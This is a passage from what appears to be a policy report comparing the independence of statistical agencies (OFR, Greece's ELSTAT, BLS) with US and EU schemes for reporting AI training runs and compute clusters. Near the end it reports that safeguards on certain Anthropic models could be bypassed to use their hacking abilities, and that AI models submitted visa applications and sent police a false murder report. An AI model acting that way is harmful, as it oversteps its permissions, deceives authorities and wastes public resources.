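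These protections have not prevented deep cuts. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council and, with its approval, sets the fees. The director must also consult the Secretary on the budget and the number of staff. OFR has had no confirmed director since 2022, and an acting head has less standing to resist cuts.

| Fiscal year | Spending | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $70.5 million | 111 |
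| 2022 | $76.7 million | 119 |
| 2023 | $98.9 million | 134 |
| 2024 | $119.1 million | 162 |
| 2025 | $100.5 million | 189 |
| 2026 (estimate) | $85.5 million | 72 |
| 2027 (estimate) | $62.0 million | 72 |

The staff figure for 2025 is an average, so it does not show most of the fall. OFR had 205 employees in January 2025 and 109 at the end of September, after many employees accepted offers to resign. In March 2026 it announced layoffs that would leave about 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). The first Trump administration had also cut the staff, from 210 to 152 during fiscal 2018 and by another 40 soon afterward.

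Lack of money does not explain the latest cuts. OFR expected to have $153.4 million available in 2026, including balances from earlier years, and planned to spend $85.5 million. Because fees on banks fund OFR, the cuts also do not reduce the federal deficit. An AI agency funded by fees on developers could face similar cuts if a cabinet secretary controlled its fees and staffing.

The cuts have affected OFR's main work. The division that collects the data is to shrink from 29 people to 10. OFR also closed a platform, launched in 2023, where the Council's members could analyze data together. Employees speaking anonymously told Government Executive that the administration had worked to limit what OFR published. The Treasury did not comment. The law's ban on prior review covers congressional testimony but does not mention research papers.

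Some Republicans want to abolish OFR. Senator Ted Cruz introduced bills to do so in 2019, 2021 and 2023, according to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research*. A provision in a 2025 budget bill would have closed the office, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in such a bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, argued that OFR duplicated other agencies' work.

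That criticism is partly fair for OFR's research, since the Federal Reserve publishes its own financial stability reports twice a year. It is much weaker for OFR's collection of data on uncleared repo. When OFR proposed the collection, one commenter pointed to the reports that fund managers already file, but nobody identified another source of daily data on individual loans.

### Has it given early warning?

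OFR's defenders describe it as an early warning system. Greg Feldberg of the Yale School of Management made this argument in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*, and more than 50 former officials and academics wrote to Congress in support of the office. OFR's record is hard to judge, partly because it can warn regulators in private.

OFR could not have given a full warning in 2019 and 2020 because it could not see much of the borrowing. The Council had asked for repo data three years before the first episode, so officials knew about the gap but had not yet closed it. The complete collection began nearly nine years after that request. Even with that collection, OFR would not have seen the debts of Archegos Capital, an investment firm that borrowed about $30 billion through derivatives before it failed and hurt several large financial companies. Those derivatives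 resemble repo but fall outside the rule.

OFR's latest annual report did warn of several dangers. According to The New Republic's *Trump Is Silencing Government Warning Signals of an Economic Crash*, the report described what would happen if large lenders suddenly stopped renewing repo loans, and found that about 7 percent of bank assets were loans to lightly regulated lenders. But these warnings were not unique, since the Federal Reserve, the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have also warned about hedge funds' borrowing. Regulators also cannot tell when to act from a general warning that borrowing is high.

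Detailed data can also show that a risk is smaller than feared. In a Federal Reserve study, *The Surprising Stability of Hedge Fund Repo Haircuts*, Neamtu (2026) examined whether lenders raise haircuts in a crisis and so force hedge funds to sell. *Margin spiral myth* (Knab, 2026) reports that haircuts on cleared repo stayed flat in March 2020 and in three later shocks. The result may not hold for uncleared repo, where firms negotiate haircuts themselves, and nobody can repeat the full test there because daily reporting began only in December 2024.

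The collection has not ended uncertainty about hedge funds either. In October 2026 the IMF still called them "inherently opaque" and put their share of the Treasury market at 9 percent, according to The Standard's *IMF says hedge funds' market footprint growing, merits closer scrutiny* (2026). OFR's estimate for the end of 2025 was 7 percent. The two estimates probably use different dates and definitions, but the gap between them is a fifth or more of the funds' holdings.

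OFR's budget report tracks the number of identifiers issued, how often regulators adopt its data standards, whether its websites are up to date and how promptly it answers the Council. None of these measures shows whether OFR spotted a danger in time. The evidence supports the more modest claim that regulators can now see debts they previously had to guess at.

An AI office would have less evidence to guide its data collection. Financial officials learned from the crises of 1998, 2008 and 2020 that heavy short-term borrowing is dangerous, so they knew which figures to collect. Officials have no comparable history linking the size or timing of a training run to a particular harm, so they could collect complete data on compute and still not know which figures indicate danger.

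## Political pressure on statisticians in Greece and the United States

Political pressure in Greece and the United States targeted individual statisticians whose figures had embarrassed a government, whereas the cuts at EIA and OFR weakened whole offices. Greek prosecutors pursued Andreas Georgiou, who ran the national statistics office, for more than a decade. President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), on the day of a weak jobs report.

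### How Greece's deficit figures fell apart

EU governments must report their budget deficits to Eurostat and keep them below 3 percent of GDP. In 2009 the Greek government forecast a deficit of 3.7 percent. That October a newly elected Socialist government raised the forecast to 12.5 percent, according to EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics*.

The jump in the deficit figure did not by itself prove fraud, because a forecast can miss badly in a recession without anyone lying. EU finance ministers asked the European Commission to investigate, and its *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics*, published in January 2010, found "deliberate misreporting of figures by the Greek authorities in 2009", as quoted by EUobserver. According to European Sources Online's *Greece condemned for falsifying data* (2010), the Commission also found that political pressure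 had obstructed the collection of accurate data, and it warned that the true deficit might be even higher than the new government had admitted.

Eurostat had already issued a "general reservation" about the figures, a public warning that it could not validate them because of "significant uncertainties", according to an EU Council decision. In February the Commission opened legal proceedings against Greece over its duty to report reliable statistics.

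Georgiou, who had worked at the International Monetary Fund, became president of the Greek statistics office, ELSTAT, on August 2, 2010. On November 10 he sent Eurostat revised figures, and days later Eurostat published a new figure for Greece's 2009 deficit.

| Date | Greek deficit for 2009, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Before October 2009 | 3.7% (forecast) |
| October 2009 | 12.5% (forecast) |
| April 2010 | 13.6% |
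| November 2010 | 15.4% |

The 2010 figures come from two reports by the news agency MNI, one in April (MNI 2010) and one in November. The reported deficit rose by 11.7 points between the first forecast and the last figure. Georgiou's office added only 1.8 of those points, about 15 percent of the correction, and the other 9.9 came before he took the job.

His correction still caused political problems. The government had promised to cut the deficit to 8.1 percent of GDP by the end of 2010, and the higher starting point made that unlikely. Greece was then under a three-year economic program, so a larger deficit implied deeper spending cuts or higher taxes, and many Greeks were already angry about both.

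### The prosecutions

Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into Georgiou in September 2011, according to *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case* in Amstat News, the American Statistical Association's magazine. They pursued an allegation that he had inflated the deficit, but it never led to a conviction. They had more success with a procedural charge. Georgiou had sent the figures to Eurostat without first asking ELSTAT's seven-member board to approve them.

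Georgiou relied on the European Statistics Code of Practice, which gives the heads of national statistics offices "sole responsibility" for statistical methods and for the content and timing of releases. A court in Athens acquitted him in December 2016. The prosecutor appealed, and in August 2017 the appeal court convicted him of breach of duty and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The judges reasoned that Greek law made ELSTAT as a body responsible for publishing statistics. In their view, Georgiou had bypassed the board to strengthen his own power, becoming a "quasi-one-person executive organ".

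An organization can reasonably require a board to approve its chief's decisions, and a board can protect a statistics office from a chief who follows a minister's orders. But a board that votes on a deficit figure can also reject it because its members dislike it. The European code avoids this by leaving the decision to one professional. Greek law gave the decision to the board, so Georgiou could comply with both only if the board agreed with him.

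He asked Greece's highest criminal court to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which interprets EU rules. In June 2018 the Greek court rejected his appeal without mentioning the request. In *Case of Georgiou v. Greece* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that this silence had violated his right to a fair trial. The judges wrote that Greece should reopen the case if he asked.

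The court ruled only that the Greek judges had to give reasons for refusing the referral, and it took no position on whether Georgiou should have consulted the board. Some of his supporters have overstated that judgment, including Xafa, who wrote in *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT's Andreas Georgiou continues* that the court acquitted him. Greece challenged the ruling in June 2023 and withdrew the challenge in July, according to Amstat News (2023). In May 2023, the Greek Supreme Court had also annulled a ruling against him for "simple slander", an offense that can include true statements that damage someone's reputation.

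Georgiou then asked the Greek courts to reopen the breach-of-duty case. The Supreme Court annulled his conviction in September 2026, according to Bankingnews' *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026), a Greek news report. This was 15 years after the investigation began and 11 years after he left office. The ruling clears his name, but it can do little to reassure a statistician who fears a similarly long legal fight over publishing an unwelcome figure.

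### The audit powers Eurostat gained

Before 2010, Eurostat could question a government's figures, visit its statisticians and publish a reservation about the figures, but it had no general right to examine the underlying accounts. Investors could learn from a reservation that the Greek figures were doubtful, but not what the correct figures were.

EU governments changed the regulation in July 2010. When Eurostat identifies significant risks or problems with a country's data, it can now make a "methodological visit" and inspect the accounts of central, regional and local government and of social security funds. It can also ask for the detailed budget and accounting records behind a total. A 2011 law added fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP for eurozone countries that misrepresent their deficit or debt deliberately or through serious negligence. The European Commission also reports to the European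 Parliament and the Council on the quality of the data, for example in *On the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011).

These powers are similar to EIA's right to enter a company's premises and copy its records, except that Eurostat inspects a government. They also help national statisticians, who can now refuse a minister's request for a lower deficit figure by pointing out that Eurostat may check it against the ledgers.

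### The jobs report of August 1, 2025

BLS publishes an estimate each month of how many jobs American employers added. Its report of August 1, 2025, put the gain for July at 73,000, which was lower than economists had expected. It also cut the estimates for the two previous months:

- May fell from 144,000 to 19,000
- June fell from 147,000 to 14,000

Together the revisions lowered estimated employment by 258,000 jobs. Later that day Trump dismissed McEntarfer, whom President Joe Biden had appointed. Trump wrote that the numbers "were RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", and that she had "faked the Jobs Numbers" in 2024 to help his opponent, Kamala Harris. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes these posts and notes that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation or incompetence.

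Trump cited two earlier corrections as support, one for 818,000 jobs that BLS had overcounted in the year to March 2024 and one for 112,000 in August and September of that year. BLS itself had announced both before the November election. An agency trying to help Harris would have had reason to wait until after the vote.

### Why first estimates change

In *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, Manning and Mance explain how revisions arise. They work at BLS, so they have an interest in defending its methods, but anyone can check the steps they describe.

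The survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with 622,000 worksites, and asks about the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. BLS usually has 9 to 16 days to collect answers before it starts calculating its first estimate. A company that pays monthly may not have closed its books by then, and some large firms miss the deadline. BLS collects late answers for another six weeks, recalculates its adjustment for seasonal patterns, and publishes two further estimates.

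A small change in the answers can move the headline figure a long way, because BLS reports the difference between two very large numbers. American employers have about 159 million workers. Suppose that firms with 70 percent of the jobs answer on time and report growth of 0.1 percent, while the rest answer late and report an equal decline:

first estimate: 159 million × 0.1% = 159,000 jobs

later estimate: 159 million × (0.7 × 0.1% − 0.3 × 0.1%) ≈ 64,000 jobs

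The revision would lower the job count by 95,000 even though nobody had made a mistake. The larger downward revision of 258,000 jobs in August 2025 was only about 0.16 percent of total employment.

Errors from new and closing businesses take longer to correct. BLS builds its sample from unemployment insurance tax records, which reach it seven to nine months late, and in practice it takes at least a year to start collecting data from a new firm. Closed firms rarely respond. BLS estimates the effect in the meantime and corrects the estimate when the tax records arrive.

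Revisions since the dismissal have gone in both directions. *Private Sector Employers Created 46,000 Jobs, Governments Shed 17,000 Jobs* (Richter, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026, BLS first raised its figures for June and July, then cut those for July and August. A month later, it raised its September estimate from 29,000 to 60,000, according to IndustryWeek's *October Jobs Report* (2026). Late survey responses would produce this pattern, whereas a campaign against one party would presumably push the revisions in one direction.

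The White House had a more reasonable complaint about quality. Its spokesperson Taylor Rogers told Straight Arrow News (*Trump claims US economic data is 'rigged'*) that BLS had failed the public with "notoriously unreliable data, massive revisions and lack of leadership". The estimates are imprecise. The 90 percent margin of error is now around 122,000 jobs, and about half of the monthly gains reported in 2026 were too small to distinguish from zero, according to *US jobs report* (2026), an opinion column in Mint. But replacing the commissioner does not make companies answer its surveys faster. BLS could reduce revisions by publishing later, which would leave the Federal Reserve and investors waiting, or by spending more on collection.

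### The succession and the state of the bureau

William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy, ran BLS for the following year. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the agency, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. He then chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House. According to the Greek news site Dnews, Matsumoto said at his hearing in June 2026 that he knew of no fabricated data during his time at the agency and that large revisions had technical explanations.

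The Senate HELP Committee announced that it had approved Matsumoto by 12 votes to 11, on party lines. On August 7 the Senate confirmed him by 51 to 47, in a single vote that also covered dozens of other nominees. Mutikani (2026) reported in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that hours before the vote, BLS had published the largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. The staff evidently did not hold back bad news to please the President or help their next commissioner.

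Matsumoto took over a weaker agency. BLS lost many experienced economists and statisticians in the layoffs and resignations of 2025, and more than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026. It has begun hiring again, mostly at entry level. It cut the sample for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. The 43-day government shutdown in 2025 left it without an October unemployment rate, the first such gap in its history. According to *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny* (Heckman, 2026), Representative Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees labor, called in August 2026 for a hearing on staff losses and vacancies at the statistical agencies.

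Response rates were falling long before the dismissal. The Census Bureau says they have declined for years in all its household surveys, including the one behind the unemployment rate, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). McEntarfer has attributed the decline to people and businesses being harder to reach, and to budget cuts that fell mostly on the field staff who contact them. BLS funding has fallen by more than 20 percent since 2010 after inflation, according to the Mint column. Nobody appears to have shown that the dismissal made companies less willing to answer.

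Bloom and colleagues tried to measure the dismissal's effect on trust using an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. From the index's increase between the week before the dismissal and the week after, they estimated a loss of about $20 billion in economic output, compared with a BLS budget of $704 million. The estimate is rough because the dismissal came on the same day as a weak jobs report and one day after Trump ordered new tariffs, either of which would have made newspapers write about uncertainty. Groshen also ran BLS from 2013 to 2017, so she has a personal interest in its standing. The study supports the claim that the dismissal alarmed people, but one week of newspaper articles can't establish a precise price for lost trust.

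### Which safeguards held

| Safeguard | Greece | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Georgiou served all five years | Trump dismissed McEntarfer about a year and a half into a four-year term |
| Control over content | The European code gave it to Georgiou, but an appeal court convicted him for using it | The 2024 rule gives it to the agency, and no one has found altered figures |
| Preset release dates | Did not figure in the dispute | BLS kept them, except when the shutdown stopped its work |
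| Screening of the agency's head | International experts propose a candidate and a minister appoints | The President nominates and the Senate confirms |
| Outside audit | Eurostat, with stronger powers since 2010 | Inspectors general, whose first reviews can start in December 2026 |

The American fixed term never offered much protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Commissioner; appointment and tenure of office; compensation*, the BLS commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed", and the law lists no grounds for removal. A President can therefore dismiss a commissioner for poor work, for an unwelcome statistic or without giving a reason. The President can remove EIA's Administrator just as freely, although a clause protects the agency's reports. Georgiou's term did protect him from removal, and he stayed in office for nearly four years after the criminal investigation began, but it could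 not protect him from the courts.

Preset release dates worked better. BLS normally publishes the jobs report on the third Friday after the survey week, so everyone would notice a delay. The 2024 regulation on statistical agencies' duties extends this practice. OMB requires each agency to publish each year's release calendar before the year starts and to explain any change publicly. Departments must let their statistical agencies publish without clearing the content, and department staff may not comment on the figures until they are out.

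That regulation was already in force when Trump dismissed McEntarfer. It binds statistical agencies and their parent departments, and OMB could not have used it to take away a power of dismissal that Congress had left with the President. The regulation was weak even where it did apply. Departments must allow agencies to set up and manage their own advisory groups, "in accordance with applicable law", yet in 2025 the administration disbanded the boards that advised BLS and the Commerce Department's statisticians. Inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, will check compliance and whether each agency has enough resources, but not before December 10, 2026. Agencies and departments have until the same date to revise policies that conflict with the rule, according to FedScoop.

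In the United States, outsiders monitor BLS data in place of an auditor. Groshen says that a group of former officials and experienced users stays in touch with BLS staff and watches the data "like a hawk". She told Straight Arrow News that the group had seen no evidence of tampering. The group can notice when one data series stops agreeing with others, but unlike Eurostat, it has no right to inspect the agency's files.

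The appointment process also provided some protection. Senators from the President's party blocked a nominee they did not trust, and the eventual commissioner came from the agency's staff. In Greece, an international committee of experts proposed the current president of ELSTAT, Athanasios Katsis, before the economy minister appointed him in 2026, according to the Greek news site Ypaithros. But this screening applies only once there is a vacancy, and a dismissal created the one at BLS.

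The career staff may have mattered more than any written rule. Matsumoto told senators that he would be the only political appointee at BLS and that career staff would approve any change in method. The administration is moving about 50,000 federal employees into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which unions say would make them easier to dismiss. Groshen fears that the change will reach the statistical agencies. If it did, a President could replace the people who calculate the figures as well as the person who announces them.

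### The case for political control

The argument for letting a President dismiss the BLS commissioner is that voters elect the President to run the executive branch, which includes BLS. If a commissioner cannot be dismissed, voters cannot hold anyone responsible for the agency's poor work. On this view, independence gives unelected experts power over figures that affect interest rates and benefit payments, and a leader who has lost confidence in an agency's head should be able to choose another. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on a similar premise when it presumes that agencies may share data because the President controls them all. The Greek appeal court's objection to a "one-person" office was related, since the court also distrusted an expert who answered to nobody.

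The argument is persuasive about much of an agency's work. Elected officials decide which surveys to fund, and the 2024 rule requires agencies to consult their departments about which statistics would be useful. A commissioner who repeatedly missed release dates or lost confidential files should be dismissed.

The case for presidential control is much weaker for the results themselves. Groshen replies that statisticians "produce numbers that affect policy" but do not hold "a policy-influencing job". The unemployment rate is a measurement, not a decision that a newly elected President can make differently. Voters also use these figures to judge the President, so a President who controls them weakens the accountability that justifies the control. Congress could reconcile the two positions by allowing removal only for neglect of duty or incompetence, with a written explanation. The courts might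 not accept this limit on the President, and a determined administration could still find a pretext, but it would have to produce evidence of the kind that was missing in August 2025.

### What a company could conclude about a secrecy pledge

Neither government is known to have looked at companies' confidential answers in these disputes. The cases are indirectly relevant to confidentiality, because the statisticians who resist pressure over published figures would also have to refuse requests for a company's file.

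Under the 2024 rule, the head of a statistical agency alone decides who may see confidential data, and even the cabinet secretary above the agency needs the head's authorization. This is a strong barrier while the head is willing to refuse, but Trump showed that a President can replace the head in a day. A successor who complied with an improper request would still risk prison under CIPSEA, a harsher penalty than losing the job for refusing. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and the President can pardon, so the threat of prison is weakest when the request comes from the President.

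A breach of secrecy would also be harder to detect than a false statistic. Thousands of economists compare the jobs figures with payroll records, tax receipts and private surveys, but nobody outside an agency can tell whether an official has read one company's return, as with the Bureau of Mines' files in the 1950s. The 2024 rule requires agencies to log every access to confidential data and to report on how they have dealt with any unauthorized access within 30 days. However, the report goes to the government's chief statistician, who works in the White House budget office, and the rule's procedure for such cases does not require the agency to tell the company.

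As well as checking the form for a CIPSEA pledge, a company's lawyers would therefore ask whether the agency's head can be dismissed at will and whether anyone outside the administration reads the access logs. The answers matter less for information that is sensitive only briefly. A developer that reports the start date of a training run needs the pledge to last only until it releases the model, perhaps a few months. The location and layout of its largest cluster, however, could stay sensitive for a decade, through several changes of President and probably several agency heads.

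## Government reporting of AI training runs and clusters

In 2024, the US Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act to order AI developers to report on their largest models, and the European Union (EU) now requires similar reports under its AI Act. Both sets of reports go to officials who can also restrict the companies that file them, rather than to a statistical agency.

### The 2023 executive order

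The American scheme began with the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report. Companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models" had to describe their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

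The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A developer can't be sure that a model fits this description before training it. The order therefore set reporting thresholds in compute, which applied until the Commerce Department chose others:

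- for most models, more than 10^26 operations in training
- for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations
- for clusters, a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, with the machines in one data center and linked at more than 100 gigabits a second

These numbers were high for the time. The training run described earlier, with 10,000 chips running for 60 days, performs about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, or roughly a quarter of the threshold for most models. A cluster of the same chips would need 100,000 of them to reach 10^20 operations a second. With the power figures used earlier for the data center survey, it would draw about 175 megawatts, while EIA proposes to survey data centers from 1 megawatt. If that cluster ran at half its peak speed, it could complete a reportable training run in about three weeks:

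10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 10^20) = 2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 23 days

The order also required American cloud providers to keep records and report on foreign customers, including those who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks, according to the White House's *House Document 118-75*. Biden based this requirement on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. The reports would have given officials a second source of information on some training runs, but only those by foreign customers.

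### A defense production law as the authority

Biden had no statute on AI reporting, so he used the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the President take steps to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. It also lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises and take sworn testimony where necessary or appropriate to carry out the Act. This power explicitly includes studies of whether an industry can support the national defense.

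Earlier Presidents had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already used it to survey industries on behalf of the military and other agencies. Those surveys usually cover employment, production, finances and supply chains. BIS also had standing OMB approval for them, which saved the months a new survey would have needed. On January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, BIS issued a mandatory AI survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the new requirement three days later.

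The Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried to survey cryptocurrency miners in the same week. Its main mistake was claiming an emergency, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not have to do. BIS also had fewer respondents, and no company is known to have sued it.

### The proposed quarterly reports

One survey could only describe the industry in early 2024. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed a permanent version and gave the public 30 days to comment. It would have worked as follows:

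1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it had carried out a training run or acquired a cluster above the threshold, or planned to within six months.
2. BIS would send the company detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
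4. A company that dropped below the threshold would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

The detailed questions had to cover four topics. The first was current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attack. The second was who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company protected them. The third was the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The fourth was any other information on safety or on risks to national security, which would have given BIS wide discretion over what to ask.

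Even with six months' notice, the quarterly schedule could let a company finish a training run before BIS learned of it. If a company decided on April 16, the day after a deadline, to begin a 60-day run on May 1, it would finish on June 30 and first report the run on July 15. BIS would then send questions, and the answers might not arrive until the middle of August. Officials who wanted to act before a run ended would need a report whenever a company's plans changed.

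BIS also tried to define how companies should count operations. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third would count as two operations, because a developer who counted it as one could halve its total. Training included any process by which a model learns from data, so later refinement counted as well as the first stage. But the threshold applied to "any AI model training run", and BIS did not make clear whether to add separate stages together. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations in the first stage and 3 × 10^25 in refinement would exceed the threshold only if the stages were added together.

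For clusters, BIS dropped the order's condition that the machines be in one data center, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between neighboring sites. It also raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would have let a company avoid reporting by using slower links, though its training would probably have been slower.

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. The wide range is surprising because BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though it noted that the model threshold was higher than the compute used to train virtually all models then in use. It estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, less than half of what OFR expects from a firm that reports its repo loans every day.

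### Confidentiality under the Defense Production Act

The Act forbids officials to publish or disclose confidential answers unless the President decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. An official who illegally discloses them faces up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine, much lighter penalties than CIPSEA's.

The Act also protects companies' answers less than CIPSEA does. The President can lift their confidentiality without asking the company or Congress. The Act does not limit use of the answers to statistical purposes, so BIS could use a company's figures to decide how to treat that company. BIS also conducts many of its surveys at the request of the Defense Department and other agencies, which want to use the results. The proposal contained no plan to publish statistics. With at most 15 respondents, several of them much larger than the rest, BIS would have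 struggled to publish any total without revealing a company's answer.

BIS is also a regulator, since it administers export controls. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Officials had heard from another American company that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched off the models for everyone. The quarterly reports would have given the department that issued this order each developer's red-team results, so a developer's staff would have had good reason to test less thoroughly or describe the results vaguely.

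### The end of the scheme

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The revocation came less than a year after the first survey and before BIS had finalized its rule, so American developers had no regular duty to report training runs or clusters.

The revocation removed BIS's instructions but left its statutory power intact. A future President could order another survey under the same Act within weeks, and a later President could cancel it just as fast. Surveys that can be cancelled so easily are a poor basis for statistics, because a single year of data shows little about how fast compute is growing. EIA can still compel answers under a 1974 law because repealing that law would take another act of Congress.

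### Federal reporting since 2025

The US government has since relied mostly on voluntary agreements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center had by then completed more than 40 assessments. It has no permanent legal standing, and the companies could presumably withdraw. Testing shows what a finished model can do, which may matter more for safety than its compute, but it does not necessarily reveal how many chips the developer has or when it will start training the next model.

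Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, also did not impose licensing. According to the Congressional Research Service, it aims to expand voluntary national security oversight of the most advanced models. In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). These commitments concern companies' checks on themselves rather than reporting to the government.

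The administration took a firmer line on incidents. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It soon told developers to report security incidents and repair the damage, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

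The demand followed disclosures by Anthropic. One of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, and a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder, according to RMF24's Polish-language report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The force described reporting as a national security obligation but named no penalty, and neither news report cites a law behind the demand, so a company that didn't report would risk the administration's anger more than a fine.

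Clayton's force can pass what it learns to law enforcement. The Justice Department has set up its own task force on the subject, which includes the FBI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Under this arrangement, a company reports its failures to an intelligence chief who works with prosecutors. That may suit a serious breach, where officials need to act on one company's information. It would be a bad way to collect routine figures, because companies would have their lawyers review every number.

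### Bills before Congress

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and assess safety continuously. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose when they use AI to build new models with little human involvement, according to Politico reporting cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her party will control both chambers in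 January, but Trump can veto bills.

Anthropic has been circulating a draft AI safety bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would have to report any imminent danger to the department within 72 hours of finding it. The department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge. That limit might make developers more willing to report, since officials could not stop a model on the basis of a report alone.

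These proposals are mostly about accidents, audits and dangerous capabilities. Under them, officials would learn when something had gone wrong at a particular company, but not how many chips the industry had or how many of those it used for training. Americans for Responsible Innovation's October plan comes closer to regular data collection. It would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

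### The EU's notification duty

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is more durable than an executive order. Companies must notify the European Commission when they have a general-purpose AI model with "systemic risk", meaning one capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The 60-day run described earlier would therefore have been reportable in the EU but not in the United States.

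The company has two weeks to report from the day it crosses the threshold, or from the day it knows that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate compute well in advance, so they can know before training ends that they will cross it. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, including compute used to refine the model before release and to generate synthetic training data. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations in one stage and 3 × 10^25 in another would count a total of 1.2 × 10^26.

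A notification can be very short, since it has to contain only the information that shows the model meets the condition. The company may add arguments that its model is not dangerous despite its size, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can get more information later. Developers must keep technical documentation that covers, among other things, compute, training time and energy use, and must hand it over on request.

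The file goes to the AI Office, a part of the Commission that enforces the Act. The office must protect trade secrets, but it may consult independent experts and share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it secret. It may also use a company's information against that company. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The public is supposed to get a list of the models with systemic risk, without trade secrets. The list would name large models and give some idea of how many there are, but it would not include total compute.

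Two gaps limit what the Commission can learn about the industry. The AI Act does not require anyone to report a cluster, and the data center database has no usable measure of AI computing. The Act also applies mostly to models that companies offer in the EU, so the duty to notify might not apply to a developer that trains a very large model and uses it only in its own research. BIS's rule would have covered that run because it applied to training, whether or not the developer released the model.

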